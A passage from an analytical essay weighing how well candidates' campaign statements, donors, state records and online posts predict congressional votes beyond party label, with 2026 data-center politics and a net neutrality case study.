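A member at 0.2 will probably vote for a bill at 0.3 if current law is at 0.6, because the squared distance is 0.01 to the bill and 0.16 to the law. The model does not represent specific promises. If a conservative candidate pledged to support a particular privacy rule, that answer would be averaged with the others and move *x* only slightly to the left. Tausanovitch and Warshaw therefore show that a candidate's general outlook, as measured by the questionnaire, adds little to what party already predicts. They did not match individual answers to individual bills. Ringquist and Dasse did so for environmental votes, though the improvement over party in that study may also have been small.

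Evidence suggests that the small gain is not due to careless or insincere answers. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, studied House candidates who answered Vote Smart's questionnaire at least twice between 1996 and 2008. Using only questions that appeared in all seven elections, they found that most candidates' positions barely moved, with an average change between consecutive elections of 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. When many candidates changed an answer, there was usually an obvious reason. After September 11, 2001, nearly half of those who answered in both 2000 and 2002 switched to supporting more money for defense intelligence, and only three went the other way.

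The same study casts doubt on another criticism of the questionnaire. Tausanovitch and Warshaw found that its scores showed Democrats growing more extreme, while nearly all the movement in roll-call votes was among Republicans. They concluded that the scores were both imprecise and biased as a stand-in for votes. Moskowitz and colleagues used a fixed set of questions and got a result much closer to the roll calls, in which new and more conservative Republicans account for almost all of the growing gap between the parties. The choice of questions may explain the difference. If the answers are mostly sincere and stable, the most likely reason they add so little is that party already contains most of the same information.

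### Shared views or party pressure

Party label could predict votes because members of a party agree with each other, or because leaders press them to vote together. In *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001) tried to separate these explanations. They compared House votes in the three Congresses from 1993 to 1998 with the preferences members expressed in Vote Smart's surveys during the 1996 and 1998 elections. Both party and stated preferences helped predict votes, but party had an effect beyond members' preferences on only about 40 percent of roll calls.

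That finding is compatible with the party view, even though party added nothing detectable on most votes once the researchers accounted for members' stated views. Ansolabehere and colleagues asked whether party matters to someone who already knows a member's views. A forecaster usually knows the party and must decide whether to spend time finding out the views. If Democrats and Republicans hold predictably different opinions, knowing either party or views will give most of the predictive accuracy of knowing both. Some of the votes in the study also took place before the surveys, so it is not strictly a test of forecasting.

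The study found party effects independent of members' own preferences most often on close votes, procedural votes and issues central to the parties' programs. These effects were least common on matters of conscience, such as abortion, and on issues that didn't fit the main left-right division, such as affirmative action and gun control (at least in the 1990s). A member's stated preferences are thus a poorer guide on close votes, which people most want to forecast.

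Pressure from party leaders seems to explain fairly little of why state legislators vote against their districts. Matsusaka found only suggestive evidence that it matters, and the effect did not hold up in every version of the test and had modest explanatory power. If the same is usually true of Congress, party label mainly summarizes what members believe.

Party label predicts votes much more accurately than it used to. Bonica (2016), in *Inferring Roll Call Estimates of Ideology from Campaign Contributions*, calculated how often members voted with the majority of their party, excluding nearly unanimous roll calls. In the House, predictions from party alone were right 80 percent of the time in 1979–1980 and 92 percent in 2013–2014. In the Senate, accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent over the same period. Ansolabehere and colleagues studied a Congress in which members still crossed party lines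 fairly often, so their 40 percent figure might well be higher today.

DW-NOMINATE scores, which measure members' left-right positions, predicted House votes more accurately than party alone, by 4.5 percentage points at the start of the period and 1.8 points at the end. In a vote of the full House, that is about 20 more correct predictions at the start and about eight at the end. At both points, the gain was roughly 22 percent of the errors made when predicting from party alone (4.5 / 20 and 1.8 / 8). The scores remained about as good at identifying members who broke with their party, but far fewer members did so.

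### Donors and state voting records

Bonica mainly wanted to show that forecasters can do better than Tausanovitch and Warshaw suggest. He argues that the earlier measures performed poorly because researchers had not built them to predict votes in Congress. A donor-based score normally places candidates on the line that best explains donations, which may not be the line that best explains roll calls.

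The U.S. Chamber of Commerce rates members of Congress on economic policy, and NARAL rates them on abortion. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.70 across all members, but only 0.43 among Democrats and 0.37 among Republicans. A left-right score will therefore rank members of the same party quite differently depending on how much weight it gives each issue. Congress seldom votes on abortion, but donors care about it a great deal, so a score based on donations can accurately measure which candidates donors prefer and still predict roll-call votes poorly.

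Bonica addressed this by training a model directly on voting records. He took contributions to federal candidates from 1980 to 2014 and kept the donors who had given to at least 15 different candidates with DW-NOMINATE scores. This left almost 64,000 variables, to which he added the candidate's party, state and gender and a summary of the money from smaller or less active donors. A random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, then learned how members' voting records relate to who donates to them. Some of the most informative donors were the political action committees of the Blue Dogs and the Boll Weevils, two groups of conservative Democrats, because their contributions help identify what kind of Democrat the recipient is.

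Bonica tested the model on newcomers by training it on money that sitting members had raised and applying it to money that winners had raised before entering Congress. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the eventual scores of Democrats and 0.84 with those of Republicans, so they explained about 66 and 71 percent of the variation within each party, around twice the best result in Tausanovitch and Warshaw's test of newcomers. Scores based on members' votes in their first two years predicted their career scores slightly better than the donor records did for Democrats (0.87) and equally well for Republicans (0.84). In the journal version, *Inferring Roll‐Call Scores from Campaign Contributions Using Supervised Machine Learning*, Bonica (2018) again describes early fundraising as highly informative about later votes.

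The largest misses include Greg Laughlin and Ben Nighthorse Campbell, who both won election as Democrats and later became Republicans, and Zell Miller, a Democratic senator who gave a keynote speech at the 2004 Republican convention. Their early donors had little way of foreseeing these shifts.

Bonica's result probably overstates how well his model would forecast votes in 2027, because the model was trained on data that a forecaster wouldn't yet have. Each winner appears in his data twice, once as a newcomer and once as a sitting member, with the same DW-NOMINATE score both times. As he describes the procedure, the training data included the second entry, so the model may already have been trained on a newcomer's donors paired with the score it was meant to predict. It was also trained on members who served long after some of the newcomers whose scores it was predicting.

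Even at face value, this is evidence about donors, not about anything a candidate said. It shows that party isn't the only useful information available before a winner takes office, and that records of other people's choices may be more useful than the winner's own words. *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting* (Lalisse, 2022) also found that the interests funding a member help to predict votes independently of party in both chambers. The model was over 90 percent accurate, but party alone does about as well in recent Congresses, so the independent effect is the more meaningful result.

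Donor records may be less useful on a new subject. A contribution helps the model only if the donor has already supported many members with voting records, and a group that started giving last year will not have done so. The large AI super PACs pose a further problem because they may not give to candidates at all.

Another reply to the party view, and probably the most natural one, is to look at votes in state legislatures. These votes have real consequences, and they produced the largest gain in Tausanovitch and Warshaw's House table, at 9.4 percent. However, only a third of the newcomers had such a record, and state votes predict congressional votes less well than one might expect. Among 226 members of Congress who had served in state legislatures, Bonica found correlations between state and congressional voting of just 0.58 for Democrats and 0.51 for Republicans. State legislatures spend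 much of their time on education and similar matters that Congress rarely touches, while Congress votes on defense and trade. A state vote on the same subject as the federal bill is likely to be more useful to a forecaster than a general score based on hundreds of unrelated votes, though neither study tested this.

### What members write online

Wynes and colleagues compared how much members of Congress wrote about climate with two other cues, their party and opinion in their district. They collected 401,539 tweets from 518 members in the six months before the 2020 election and had two people read the 5,350 that mentioned climate or related terms. Democrats wrote 92 percent of the 4,881 tweets that favored climate action or awareness, and Republicans wrote all 138 that opposed it.

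Within each party, members who tweeted more in favor of climate action had slightly greener voting records, with a rank correlation of 0.15 for Republicans and 0.14 for Democrats. Once the researchers controlled for party and district opinion, the relationship could easily have been due to chance. Their estimates imply that a Republican cast pro-climate votes at roughly a twelfth of the rate of a Democrat with the same tweeting habits and district support. District opinion was also a weak guide. Seventy Republicans represented places where over 55 percent of people wanted Congress to do more about global warming, yet had cast no pro-climate votes.

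Wynes and colleagues suggest two reasons why tweets failed to predict votes. First, a few Republicans posted often about climate but rarely or never voted for climate bills. Many of their posts were about carbon capture, tree planting or new technology, which a member can favor while opposing any limit on fossil fuels. Second, many Democrats from supportive districts voted for every climate bill but hardly tweeted about climate.

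The researchers advise voters to rely on party. That is fair advice for climate, but the study measured how often members raised the subject and did not test whether the content of their posts predicted votes. To a close reader, the Republicans' posts about carbon capture were arguably a good guide to their votes. The votes also came from 2019 and 2020, so many preceded the tweets. And climate was by then one of the most partisan subjects, which makes it close to the hardest possible case for finding that posts improve on party as a predictor.

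A more elaborate attempt to predict votes from members' words ran into the same difficulty. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025), Helm, Chen and colleagues used a database of over three million posts by members of Congress and instructed a language model, Meta's Llama 3, to answer as a particular member. They wrote 20 questions about each of 13 bills, gave the model the member's most relevant earlier post for each question, and had it write new posts in reply. They then predicted each member's vote from the votes of colleagues whose simulated replies were most similar. The median accuracy was 87 percent, compared with 62 percent when they used only the real posts.

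Yet on some bills, including the American Rescue Plan, the Democrats' 2021 pandemic relief law, the method did worse than assuming that everyone would follow the party. Helm and colleagues think some Republicans may have preferred the policy but voted with their leaders because the bill was certain to pass. The instructions also included the member's name, and Llama 3 came out three years after that vote, so the extra accuracy may have come partly from what the model had already learned about the member's party or even the vote itself. The 62 percent accuracy from real posts is probably a better estimate of how well the words alone predict votes.

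### Votes that divide both parties

Most of this evidence comes from periods or subjects in which party label was already an excellent guide. Campaign statements can be much more useful when both parties are divided. Suppose 220 Democrats split 130 to 90 on a hypothetical bill and 215 Republicans split 120 to 95. Guessing from party would get 185 votes wrong. If every member had stated a position in the campaign and only 75 percent voted accordingly, guessing from statements would get about 109 wrong, or 41 percent fewer. On a party-line vote with ten defectors, guessing from statements that matched 95 percent of votes would get about 22 wrong, compared with ten for party.

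Statements with a 75 percent consistency rate on the first bill are more useful than statements with a 95 percent rate on the second. A forecaster therefore needs to know the size of the party split to interpret a consistency rate. Large gains over party label are most likely on the kinds of issue where Ansolabehere and colleagues found the fewest party effects, and among members who have some reason to differ from their party. *Strategic Heterogeneity in Policy-Level Positioning*, a preprint on the platforms of 4,505 House candidates from 2018 to 2022, found that candidates' positions varied more from issue to issue in districts that were not safe for their party and where voters' preferences were mixed. A statement from such a candidate is more likely to add information to the party label, although winners from those districts may also face more pressure from both sides when they vote.

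The 92 percent figure also assumes a forecaster who knows which way both parties will go. Tausanovitch and Warshaw fitted a model to each roll call after it had happened, and Bonica's party guess assumes that each member votes with a majority whose choice is already known. On a tax cut or an abortion bill, the parties' positions are predictable enough that the figure is a reasonable estimate of the accuracy possible in advance. On a subject where a party has not yet picked a side, the forecaster must first predict which side it will take, and the statements of its winning candidates may be some of the best evidence available.

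## The case that positions on new technology are too unsettled to rely on

Skeptics think campaign statements about a new technology are poor evidence of later votes if candidates make them before the parties have chosen sides. On their account, a candidate takes a position without knowing much about the subject. Interest groups then align with one party or the other, party leaders take a side, and voters begin to associate each party with its position. By the time a bill reaches the floor, the member faces pressures that didn't exist during the campaign and adjusts their position. Research on how parties change supports much of this, though political scientists disagree about who moves first and whether individual politicians change their positions.

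### Issues that no group owns

Karol (2009), in *Party Position Change in American Politics*, treats parties as coalitions of groups with intense preferences, which politicians manage. A party may change position because one of its groups has changed its mind, because its politicians want to bring in a new group, or because they are experimenting on an issue that no group in the coalition cares much about. In *Coalition Expansion*, a chapter of the same book, Karol (2012) argues that politicians have the most freedom on these "groupless" issues, so positions may be unstable and reversals can be rapid. His examples are defense spending and taxes.

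AI in 2026 resembled a groupless issue in some ways. Conservative ranchers and farmers joined left-leaning environmental groups in opposing rural data centers, according to PBS News. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on data centers while a progressive state senator from her own party campaigned for a longer one, and that activists with Tea Party ties protested against an industry the Trump administration was promoting. Proposals from Democrats in Congress came mostly from the left of the party and had not caught on with the rest of the caucus (Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*, 2026). Republican officials urged candidates to fit their positions on data centers to local concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026).

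The comparison is imperfect because the AI super PACs are organized groups with strong preferences and a lot of money. But neither side in that fight seems firmly tied to one party, so their pressure doesn't yet produce a party line.

### How an issue becomes partisan

Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, used roll calls from 1945 to 1980 and national surveys to trace how racial desegregation came to divide the parties. Republicans in Congress began the period as the more liberal party on race. In the 1958 elections, liberal Democrats replaced several racially liberal northern Republicans in the Senate, and the gap between the parties began to close. By the late 1960s, Democrats were the more liberal party on race.

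Voters were slow to notice the change in the parties. In 1960, 56 percent saw no difference between the parties on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, and the rest split almost evenly over which party was better. Changes in Senate voting preceded the matching changes among voters by about four years, and changes in House voting preceded them by about two. In the model, voters first learn where the parties stand, then come to like or dislike them for it, and only then sort themselves into parties. Adams argues in *Abortion* that abortion transformed the parties in the same way.

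Carmines and Stimson also think that most issues never get this far, and that issue evolutions are "almost unknowable" in advance. A forecaster therefore can't assume that AI regulation will or won't become as partisan as abortion.

Data centers don't fit this model's order, because voters seem to have moved before most politicians. When Senator Bernie Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked rejected the idea, according to Axios's *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. By the following summer, 70 percent of voters in a Fox News poll opposed an AI data center in their community, and candidates of both parties were proposing pauses. State politicians also moved before national ones. In February, Republican legislators in several states wanted to pause construction, contrary to the position of President Trump and most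 Republicans in Congress, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

The leaders followed. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium on AI data centers in June (*Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot* describes Republican incumbents and candidates trying to persuade Trump before he changed his position. Frontier AI legislation may develop differently. Testing and reporting rules don't raise electricity bills, so party leaders and interest groups would have more room to define the issue before most voters had a view.

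### Whether politicians change or parties replace them

Carmines and Stimson later called turnover the principal agent of change in Congress. In their view, members fear looking unprincipled if they switch positions, so a party changes mainly when new people take the seats. If so, a party could reverse its position completely while each member's statements still reliably predicted that member's votes.

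Karol (2023), in *How Does Party Position Change Happen?*, found otherwise on gay rights, where Democrats moved from general opposition to general support. He split the growth in Democratic cosponsors of the main anti-discrimination bills into a part due to new members and a part due to *conversion*, meaning that people already in office changed:

conversion = (returning members / size of the later caucus) × (change in the share of returning members who cosponsor)

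Between 1975 and 1992, the share of House Democrats who cosponsored the original bill rose by about 31 percentage points. Conversion, in which sitting members change their position, accounted for 23 of those points, or 73 percent. It accounted for 69 percent of the increase among Senate Democrats, and for 57 to 58 percent in both chambers on the narrower bill that replaced the original in 1993.

These percentages probably overstate how many members went back on their word, because a member who hadn't cosponsored may never have taken a position. Recorded votes are better evidence. In 1993 Congress wrote a ban on openly gay service members into law, and in 2010 it repealed the ban. Among House Democrats who served in both years, 31 had voted for the ban and 44 against it in 1993. In 2010, 12 of them voted against repeal and 61 voted for it. If all 44 original opponents voted for repeal, the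 1993 votes would have correctly predicted 56 of the 73 votes in 2010, or 77 percent. A prediction that every member would vote with the party would have been right for 61, or 84 percent. Seven Democratic senators also switched, and the cloture motion would have failed if four of them had not.

Seventeen years passed between those votes, and a forecaster of the next Congress needs a position to last only two. But members can move faster than that example suggests. In 2009–2010 only a minority of House Democrats cosponsored a bill to repeal the federal law against recognizing same-sex marriages. By 2013–2014 most Democrats did, and the gap between the parties grew as much among the 271 representatives who served throughout as in the House as a whole. Barack Obama supported same-sex marriage in 1996, dropped that position as he sought higher office, opposed it in 2008 and endorsed it in 2012.

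### How much candidates know when they answer

Direct measurements of what legislators know about technical subjects are hard to find. *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches* (2024) found that evidence-based language in Congress has declined, but this is weak support for the skeptics because the study measured how members talk, not what they know. Its explanations for the decline include party leaders' control over who speaks and members' need to please their base, which could affect the speech of well-informed legislators too.

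Politicians sometimes change their positions on a technology after new information emerges. Cindy Holscher, the Democratic nominee for governor of Kansas, had voted for data center tax incentives as a state senator. By September 2026 she supported a moratorium and said she "certainly would vote differently based on the information we have now," according to Heatmap's *Should You Trust a Politician’s Pivot on Data Centers?* (2026). Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, paused new tax breaks after an independent report estimated that they had cost the state over $1 billion in revenue the previous year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Politicians can also use new information as an excuse when public opinion has turned, so neither case proves that ignorance caused the original position. But Holscher's case shows that even a recorded vote on the same issue can stop reflecting a politician's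 position within a few years.

Candidates who know little about an issue may also be weakly committed to their answers. A Swiss questionnaire distinguished firm answers from weak ones, and the weak ones matched later votes only two-thirds of the time. A yes-or-no questionnaire on AI would not record that difference.

### Reversals on data centers

In May 2026, Greenpeace released a questionnaire in which Tom Steyer, a Democrat running for governor of California, supported a temporary ban on new data centers. His spokesperson said the same day that he was not calling for one, Katzenberger and Jones (2026) report in *Tom Steyer walks back support for data center moratorium*. Earlier that year, Steyer had told a reporter that California didn't need a moratorium. The interview was therefore a better guide to his position than the questionnaire, a type of source that studies of campaign promises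 in Congress have often relied on.

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, changed his position on data centers over a few months. In April he said he did not support the national moratorium that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed. He called instead for data centers to pay for their electricity, avoid excessive water use and invest in local communities (Broadband Breakfast, *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for ‘New Social Contract’ for AI*, 2026). That summer he toured 15 Pennsylvania counties, where the anger surprised him. "We've got to pause it in states like Pennsylvania," he said after the tour (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *A new federal 'Data Center Bill of Rights'*, 2026). He told Axios he also wanted pauses in Michigan and Wisconsin.

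Khanna's shift is smaller than it first appears. He had not endorsed the national moratorium, so he could have voted against the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill in either month without contradicting himself. The resolution he introduced in August, the *Data Center Bill of Rights*, kept his demands about electricity costs and added new ones, such as a distance of 2,500 feet from homes and schools. His view of what the companies owe their neighbors held fairly steady, but he changed his answer to the question a questionnaire would probably ask, which is whether he supports a pause.

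Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, went furthest in both directions. In November 2025 he celebrated a $40 billion Google investment and called Texas the epicenter of AI development. The following September, weeks before the election, he stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to data centers until the grid operator finished an audit. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted on her website that he would lift the moratorium right after the election. He lost the election and lifted the moratorium later that month (Hawking, in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, 2026).

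These stories can't show how often politicians reverse themselves, because reporters write about the ones who do. They also concern governors and candidates for governor more than members of Congress, though senators also turned against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. A broader analysis by Jeremy Merrill of the Washington Post covered politicians' newsletters and social media posts about data centers. According to a summary by FlowingData, a data visualization site, Democrats had been negative since 2025, while Republicans stressed the benefits until early 2026, then turned negative too, and may be turning positive again. The Washington Post's *Republicans and Democrats now agree on this issue* (2026) reports that the sharp Republican turn took place over six months.

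This analysis measures tone, which is a weaker signal than support for a particular bill. A member may complain about data centers and still oppose federal limits on them, just as some Republicans posted about climate and voted against climate bills. Most of the shifts, though not Abbott's after the election, brought politicians closer to what voters wanted, and a forecaster who had watched the polls would have expected that.

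Party may also be a better guide to positions on AI in general than the data center reversals suggest. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied how politicians discussed AI and work in over 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. The mainstream and radical right supported adoption without restrictions. The left was more critical but divided. Social democrats leaned toward adoption, greens split evenly, and the radical left pressed hardest for limits. If Democrats in Congress are similarly divided, their individual statements should add more to what party label predicts than Republicans' statements do.

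### Why an unsettled issue can make statements more useful

Skeptics distrust campaign statements mainly because there is no party line, but its absence also means those statements can add to what party label predicts. Karol's data on gay rights show how far party can displace other predictors. In 1979–1980, Democrats' odds of cosponsoring the anti-discrimination bill were about 5.5 times (e^1.7) those of otherwise similar Republicans, and religion, race and type of district also made a clear difference. By 2019–2020, the odds ratio for party was about 4,900 (e^8.5), and no other characteristic in the model had a statistically detectable effect. Party had become almost enough to predict cosponsorship without the information about individual members that a forecaster needed earlier.

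Within a party, candidates' statements predict votes better than party membership does when the share of members who vote as they said they would is higher than the share who vote with the party's majority. Suppose that 60 of a party's 100 members support a bill during the campaign and 40 oppose it. If party leaders then back the bill, 30 of the 40 opponents might switch to supporting it. If the leaders stay out of it, perhaps one in ten members on each side would change their minds.

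| | Leaders back the bill | Leaders stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Vote within the party | 90 to 10 | 58 to 42 |
| Correct from campaign statements | 70 | 90 |
| Correct from party | 90 | 58 |

The same statements predict votes much better than party does in one case and much worse in the other. The skeptics are right that a forecaster can't know during the campaign which case will apply. But the leaders' position is usually public by the time of the vote, so the forecaster can then decide how much weight to give the statements. They remain somewhat useful even after the leaders take a side, since all ten holdouts in the example come from the 40 members who had opposed the bill.

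### Where the three views part

The three views differ on what happens to early positions once the parties take sides. If winners mostly vote as they said they would, they should keep those positions even when their party adopts a different one. Those who rely on party label expect most dissenters to adopt the party's position, and the skeptics expect early statements to lose most of their predictive value. Net neutrality can test these views because the parties divided on it while members with earlier public positions were still in office.

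Candidates might change their positions after taking office or in response to events, even if the parties never divide over the technology. New members of Congress receive classified briefings and hear from agencies that had no reason to contact them as candidates, and an attack or a leak can quickly change what voters want. Surveillance and encryption have split both parties internally, so votes on them can show whether personal convictions survive these pressures.

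The views also differ on how much it matters whether Congress votes on the question candidates answered. Candidates have promised action on online privacy and social media for years, so we can check how often those promises reached a vote.

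## Net neutrality: what happened as the parties took sides

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging websites for faster delivery. According to Congressional Digest, supporters of rules to enforce it worry that providers would otherwise control what people can reach online, while opponents think such rules discourage investment.

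Democrats in Congress disagreed about net neutrality rules in 2006, but by 2019 no House Democrat voted against them. Many members had stated a position before their party settled on one, so their later votes can help test how well early positions last.

### Four roll calls

In June 2006 Ed Markey, then a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, tried to add net neutrality to a telecommunications bill, but the House rejected his amendment. Later votes were about rules made by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates communications networks. The FCC announced its first set in December 2010, and in April 2011 the House passed a Congressional Review Act resolution to cancel them. The FCC adopted stronger rules in 2015 and repealed them in 2017. In May 2018 the Senate passed a resolution to undo that repeal, and in April 2019 the House passed the Save the Internet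 Act, which would have restored the 2015 rules by law.

The 2006 result of 152 to 269 comes from Voteview's *Key Vote 109th Congress > House > Vote 907*, and the party breakdown comes from the Wetmachine blog post *COPE PASSES HOUSE late Thursday Night*. The other counts come from ProPublica's *House Vote 252*, *Senate Vote 97* and *House Vote 167*. The table counts a vote to keep or restore the rules as a vote for them, and it leaves out three independents, who all voted in favor.

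| Vote | Republicans for and against the rules | Democrats for and against the rules | Wrong guesses from party alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, June 2006 | 11–211 | 140–58 | 69 of 420 |
| House, April 2011 | 2–234 | 177–6 | 8 of 419 |
| Senate, May 2018 | 3–47 | 47–0 | 3 of 97 |
| House, April 2019 | 1–190 | 231–0 | 1 of 422 |

Republicans hardly moved, since 95 percent already opposed the rules in 2006. Democratic support in the House rose from 71 percent in 2006 to 97 percent in 2011 and 100 percent in 2019. Net neutrality was nearly a party-line vote by 2011, when guessing from party would have been wrong for only 2 percent of the votes, down from 16 percent in 2006.

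Committee votes in 2006 had shown the same divisions among Democrats. The House Energy and Commerce Committee rejected Markey's amendment 34 to 22 (Markey's office, *House panel rejects net neutrality*, 2006). Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that favored the amendment, listed five Democrats who voted no and one Republican, Heather Wilson of New Mexico, who voted yes (*more on net neutrality*). Two other Democrats, Eliot Engel and Bart Stupak, voted no in the subcommittee and yes in the full committee. A similar amendment by Olympia Snowe, a Republican from Maine, and Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, failed on a tie in a Senate committee (InternetNews, *Net Neutrality Supporters Find Hope in Tie Vote*).

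None of the four floor votes changed the rules, and members had good reason to expect that. Supporters of Markey's amendment expected to lose. The White House had said the president would veto the 2011 resolution. Few people expected the House to follow the Senate in 2018. Before the 2019 vote, the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, had said that the House bill would be dead on arrival (Broadcasting & Cable's *House Votes to Re-Regulate Internet Access*). Ringquist and colleagues found that a vote's likely effect on policy influenced whether members broke their environmental promises. More members might therefore have crossed party lines on net neutrality if a vote had been likely to bind the internet providers.

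Campaign money is also hard to separate from party. MapLight, a group that tracks money in politics, found in *ideological divide on net neutrality ruling* (2011) that members who voted to cancel the rules had received an average of $27,296 from interest groups that supported doing so, compared with $3,238 for members who voted no. But 234 of the 240 members who voted to cancel them were Republicans, so most of that gap could reflect which party these groups usually support.

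### The Democrats who wrote to the FCC

Democrats were publicly divided before the 2011 vote. In October 2009, 72 House Democrats questioned the FCC's plans for new rules. Many were Blue Dogs, the party's conservative wing, or members of the Congressional Black Caucus, according to Computerwoche's *Some Democrats, minority groups question net neutrality*.

In April 2010 the FCC lost a court case over its authority to regulate internet providers. Its chairman, Julius Genachowski, then proposed to "reclassify" broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which covers common carriers such as telephone companies.

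In May, 73 House Democrats (74 by some counts) asked FCC Chairman Genachowski not to reclassify broadband as a Title II service. In their letter, excerpted in Next TV's *Dear Mr. Chairman …*, they credited the lighter regulation in place since 1998 with attracting investment, warned that reclassification would endanger jobs, and asked the FCC to wait for direction from Congress. Gene Green of Texas, who led the effort, said the letter "clearly shows it is not a partisan issue" (Next TV's *Democrats Take Aim at Title II*). Later that week, 171 House Republicans sent their own letter opposing the plan (Next TV's *House Republicans Ask Genachowski Not to Reclassify Broadband as Title II Service*). Together, the two letters had the support of 244 members, a majority of the House.

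In that year's election, 27 of the 73 Democratic signers lost, according to *Net Neutrality In The Wake Of The Election* (2010) from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that wanted the rules. At most 46 signers were therefore still in the House in April 2011, when only six Democrats voted for the resolution to cancel the FCC's rules. Even if all six had signed the letter, most of the signers still in the House must have voted to keep the rules. At least three signers, Lacy Clay, Gabrielle Giffords and Gregory Meeks, did not vote. Green missed a procedural vote on whether to take up the resolution and said he would have voted no, according to the Congressional Record's *Disapproving FCC Internet and Broadband Regulations* (2011).

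Treating the letter as a promise to vote against net neutrality would have produced poor forecasts. Assuming that 40 signers took part in the 2011 vote, including all six Democrats who voted to cancel the rules, this method would have corrected six of the eight errors made by guessing from party but added 34 new ones, for a total of 36.

But the letter contained no such promise. The signers objected to reclassification, and Genachowski dropped it and based the December rules on a different legal strategy (Benton Institute, *House Democrats aren't supporting Big Cable like they did in 2010*), so the signers could vote to keep those rules without contradicting themselves. Heath Shuler, a Democrat from North Carolina, had expressed concerns about the FCC's rule but opposed forcing an up-or-down vote to repeal it (Rep. Shuler's office, *Rep. Shuler opposes effort to strike down net neutrality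 rules*, 2011).

In 2014, after a court had rejected Genachowski's alternative, the new FCC chairman, Tom Wheeler, was again considering reclassification. Green again asked his colleagues to sign a letter against it, but only 20 of the 199 House Democrats did, the Benton Institute noted. Another 37 wrote to Wheeler in favor (Free Press' *37 Members of Congress Urge FCC Chairman Wheeler to Reclassify* (2014)). The 27 defeats in 2010 would account for about half of the drop from 73 signatures to 20. The rest came from other departures and from members who declined to sign again.

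Green was consistent. He voted against Markey's amendment in committee in 2006, and in a November 2014 letter he told Wheeler that his concern over reclassification had only grown. In that letter he also called himself "a strong supporter of net neutrality" (Green, 2014). Someone who knew only that statement would probably have guessed wrong about which side he would take on the proposal.

The 2019 vote is a much better test of whether signing the 2010 letter predicted votes, because the Save the Internet Act would have restored rules based on Title II. *74 Dems sign letter to FCC against #NetNeutrality* (2010), a blog post with a copy of the letter, lists 54 of the signers. Fourteen of them were in the House in April 2019, including Yvette Clarke, Jim Costa, Henry Cuellar and Elijah Cummings, and all 14 voted for the bill. Bobby Rush of Illinois, one of the five Democrats who voted against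 Markey's amendment in committee in 2006, also voted for it.

The 14 signers could have defended both positions, since in 2010 they had wanted the FCC to wait for direction from Congress, and in 2019 Congress was voting on whether to give it. Their other argument, that reclassification would deter investment, is harder to reconcile with the vote, because the bill imposed the same reclassification. But they had nine years to reconsider, and some experience of how the industry responded to similar rules, which the FCC had adopted by 2015. All 14 still ended up taking the party's position, much as many sitting Democrats did on gay rights in Karol's study.

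The episode gives some support to all three views of campaign statements. Green still opposed reclassification more than four years after his first letter, as one would expect if members mostly mean what they say. But party label predicted floor votes in 2011 and 2019 better than the letter did. The skeptics can point out that the 2010 letter concerned a legal method most voters had never heard of, and that Congress faced a different question a year later.

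### The 2010 pledge

In late October 2010, days before the midterm elections, the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, a liberal political action committee, announced that 95 candidates, all Democrats, had signed a pledge to protect net neutrality. The signers called net neutrality "the First Amendment of the Internet" and the open internet a vital engine for free speech, economic opportunity and civic participation. They sided with working families and small businesses against corporate attempts to control it, and each asked to be marked down as "a 21st century Internet champion." Their only commitment about their work in office was to "fight to protect Net Neutrality for the entire Internet," wired and wireless, and to keep big corporations from taking control of free speech online. Eggerton printed the full pledge in *PAC Says 95 Candidates Signed Net Neutrality Pledge*.

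This pledge is vaguer than the Americans for Tax Reform pledge on income taxes. A member could "fight to protect" net neutrality by voting for a strong bill or against a weak one. The mention of wireless networks is the most specific part, because it would have given a signer a reason to oppose rules that covered only home connections.

The pledge was also a way to raise money. Ann McLane Kuster, running for a House seat in New Hampshire, asked supporters to give $3 each to candidates who backed net neutrality, and a site collecting the donations reported over $32,000 from 1,857 people, according to Eggerton. In a Washington Examiner opinion column, *95 PCCC Pro-Net Neutrality Democrats all lost on Tuesday*, a critic of the rules found only $293 on another of the committee's donation pages and noted that the committee's website gave inconsistent numbers of signers.

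All 95 candidates who had pledged to support net neutrality lost. Opponents took this as a sign that voters had rejected the policy. Adam Green, a co-founder of the committee, replied that no sane analyst would agree. He found it notable that 95 challengers had campaigned on net neutrality while nobody had campaigned against it (Talking Points Memo's *95 Candidates Who Pledged Support For Net Neutrality Lost On Tuesday* (2010)).

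The signers' electoral circumstances explain the result much better than the pledge does. None of the 95 was an incumbent seeking reelection, CCIA noted, and most were running against Republican incumbents in a year when Republicans gained heavily. Two, Joe Sestak of Pennsylvania and Paul Hodes of New Hampshire, were sitting House members, but they were running for the Senate. Before the election, Americans for Tax Reform checked polls and race ratings and found only one signer in the lead, Kuster, who lost by two points. The group opposed the pledge and mocked its signers, but it conceded afterwards that most of the races "were decided well before the pledge was released" (Americans for Tax Reform).

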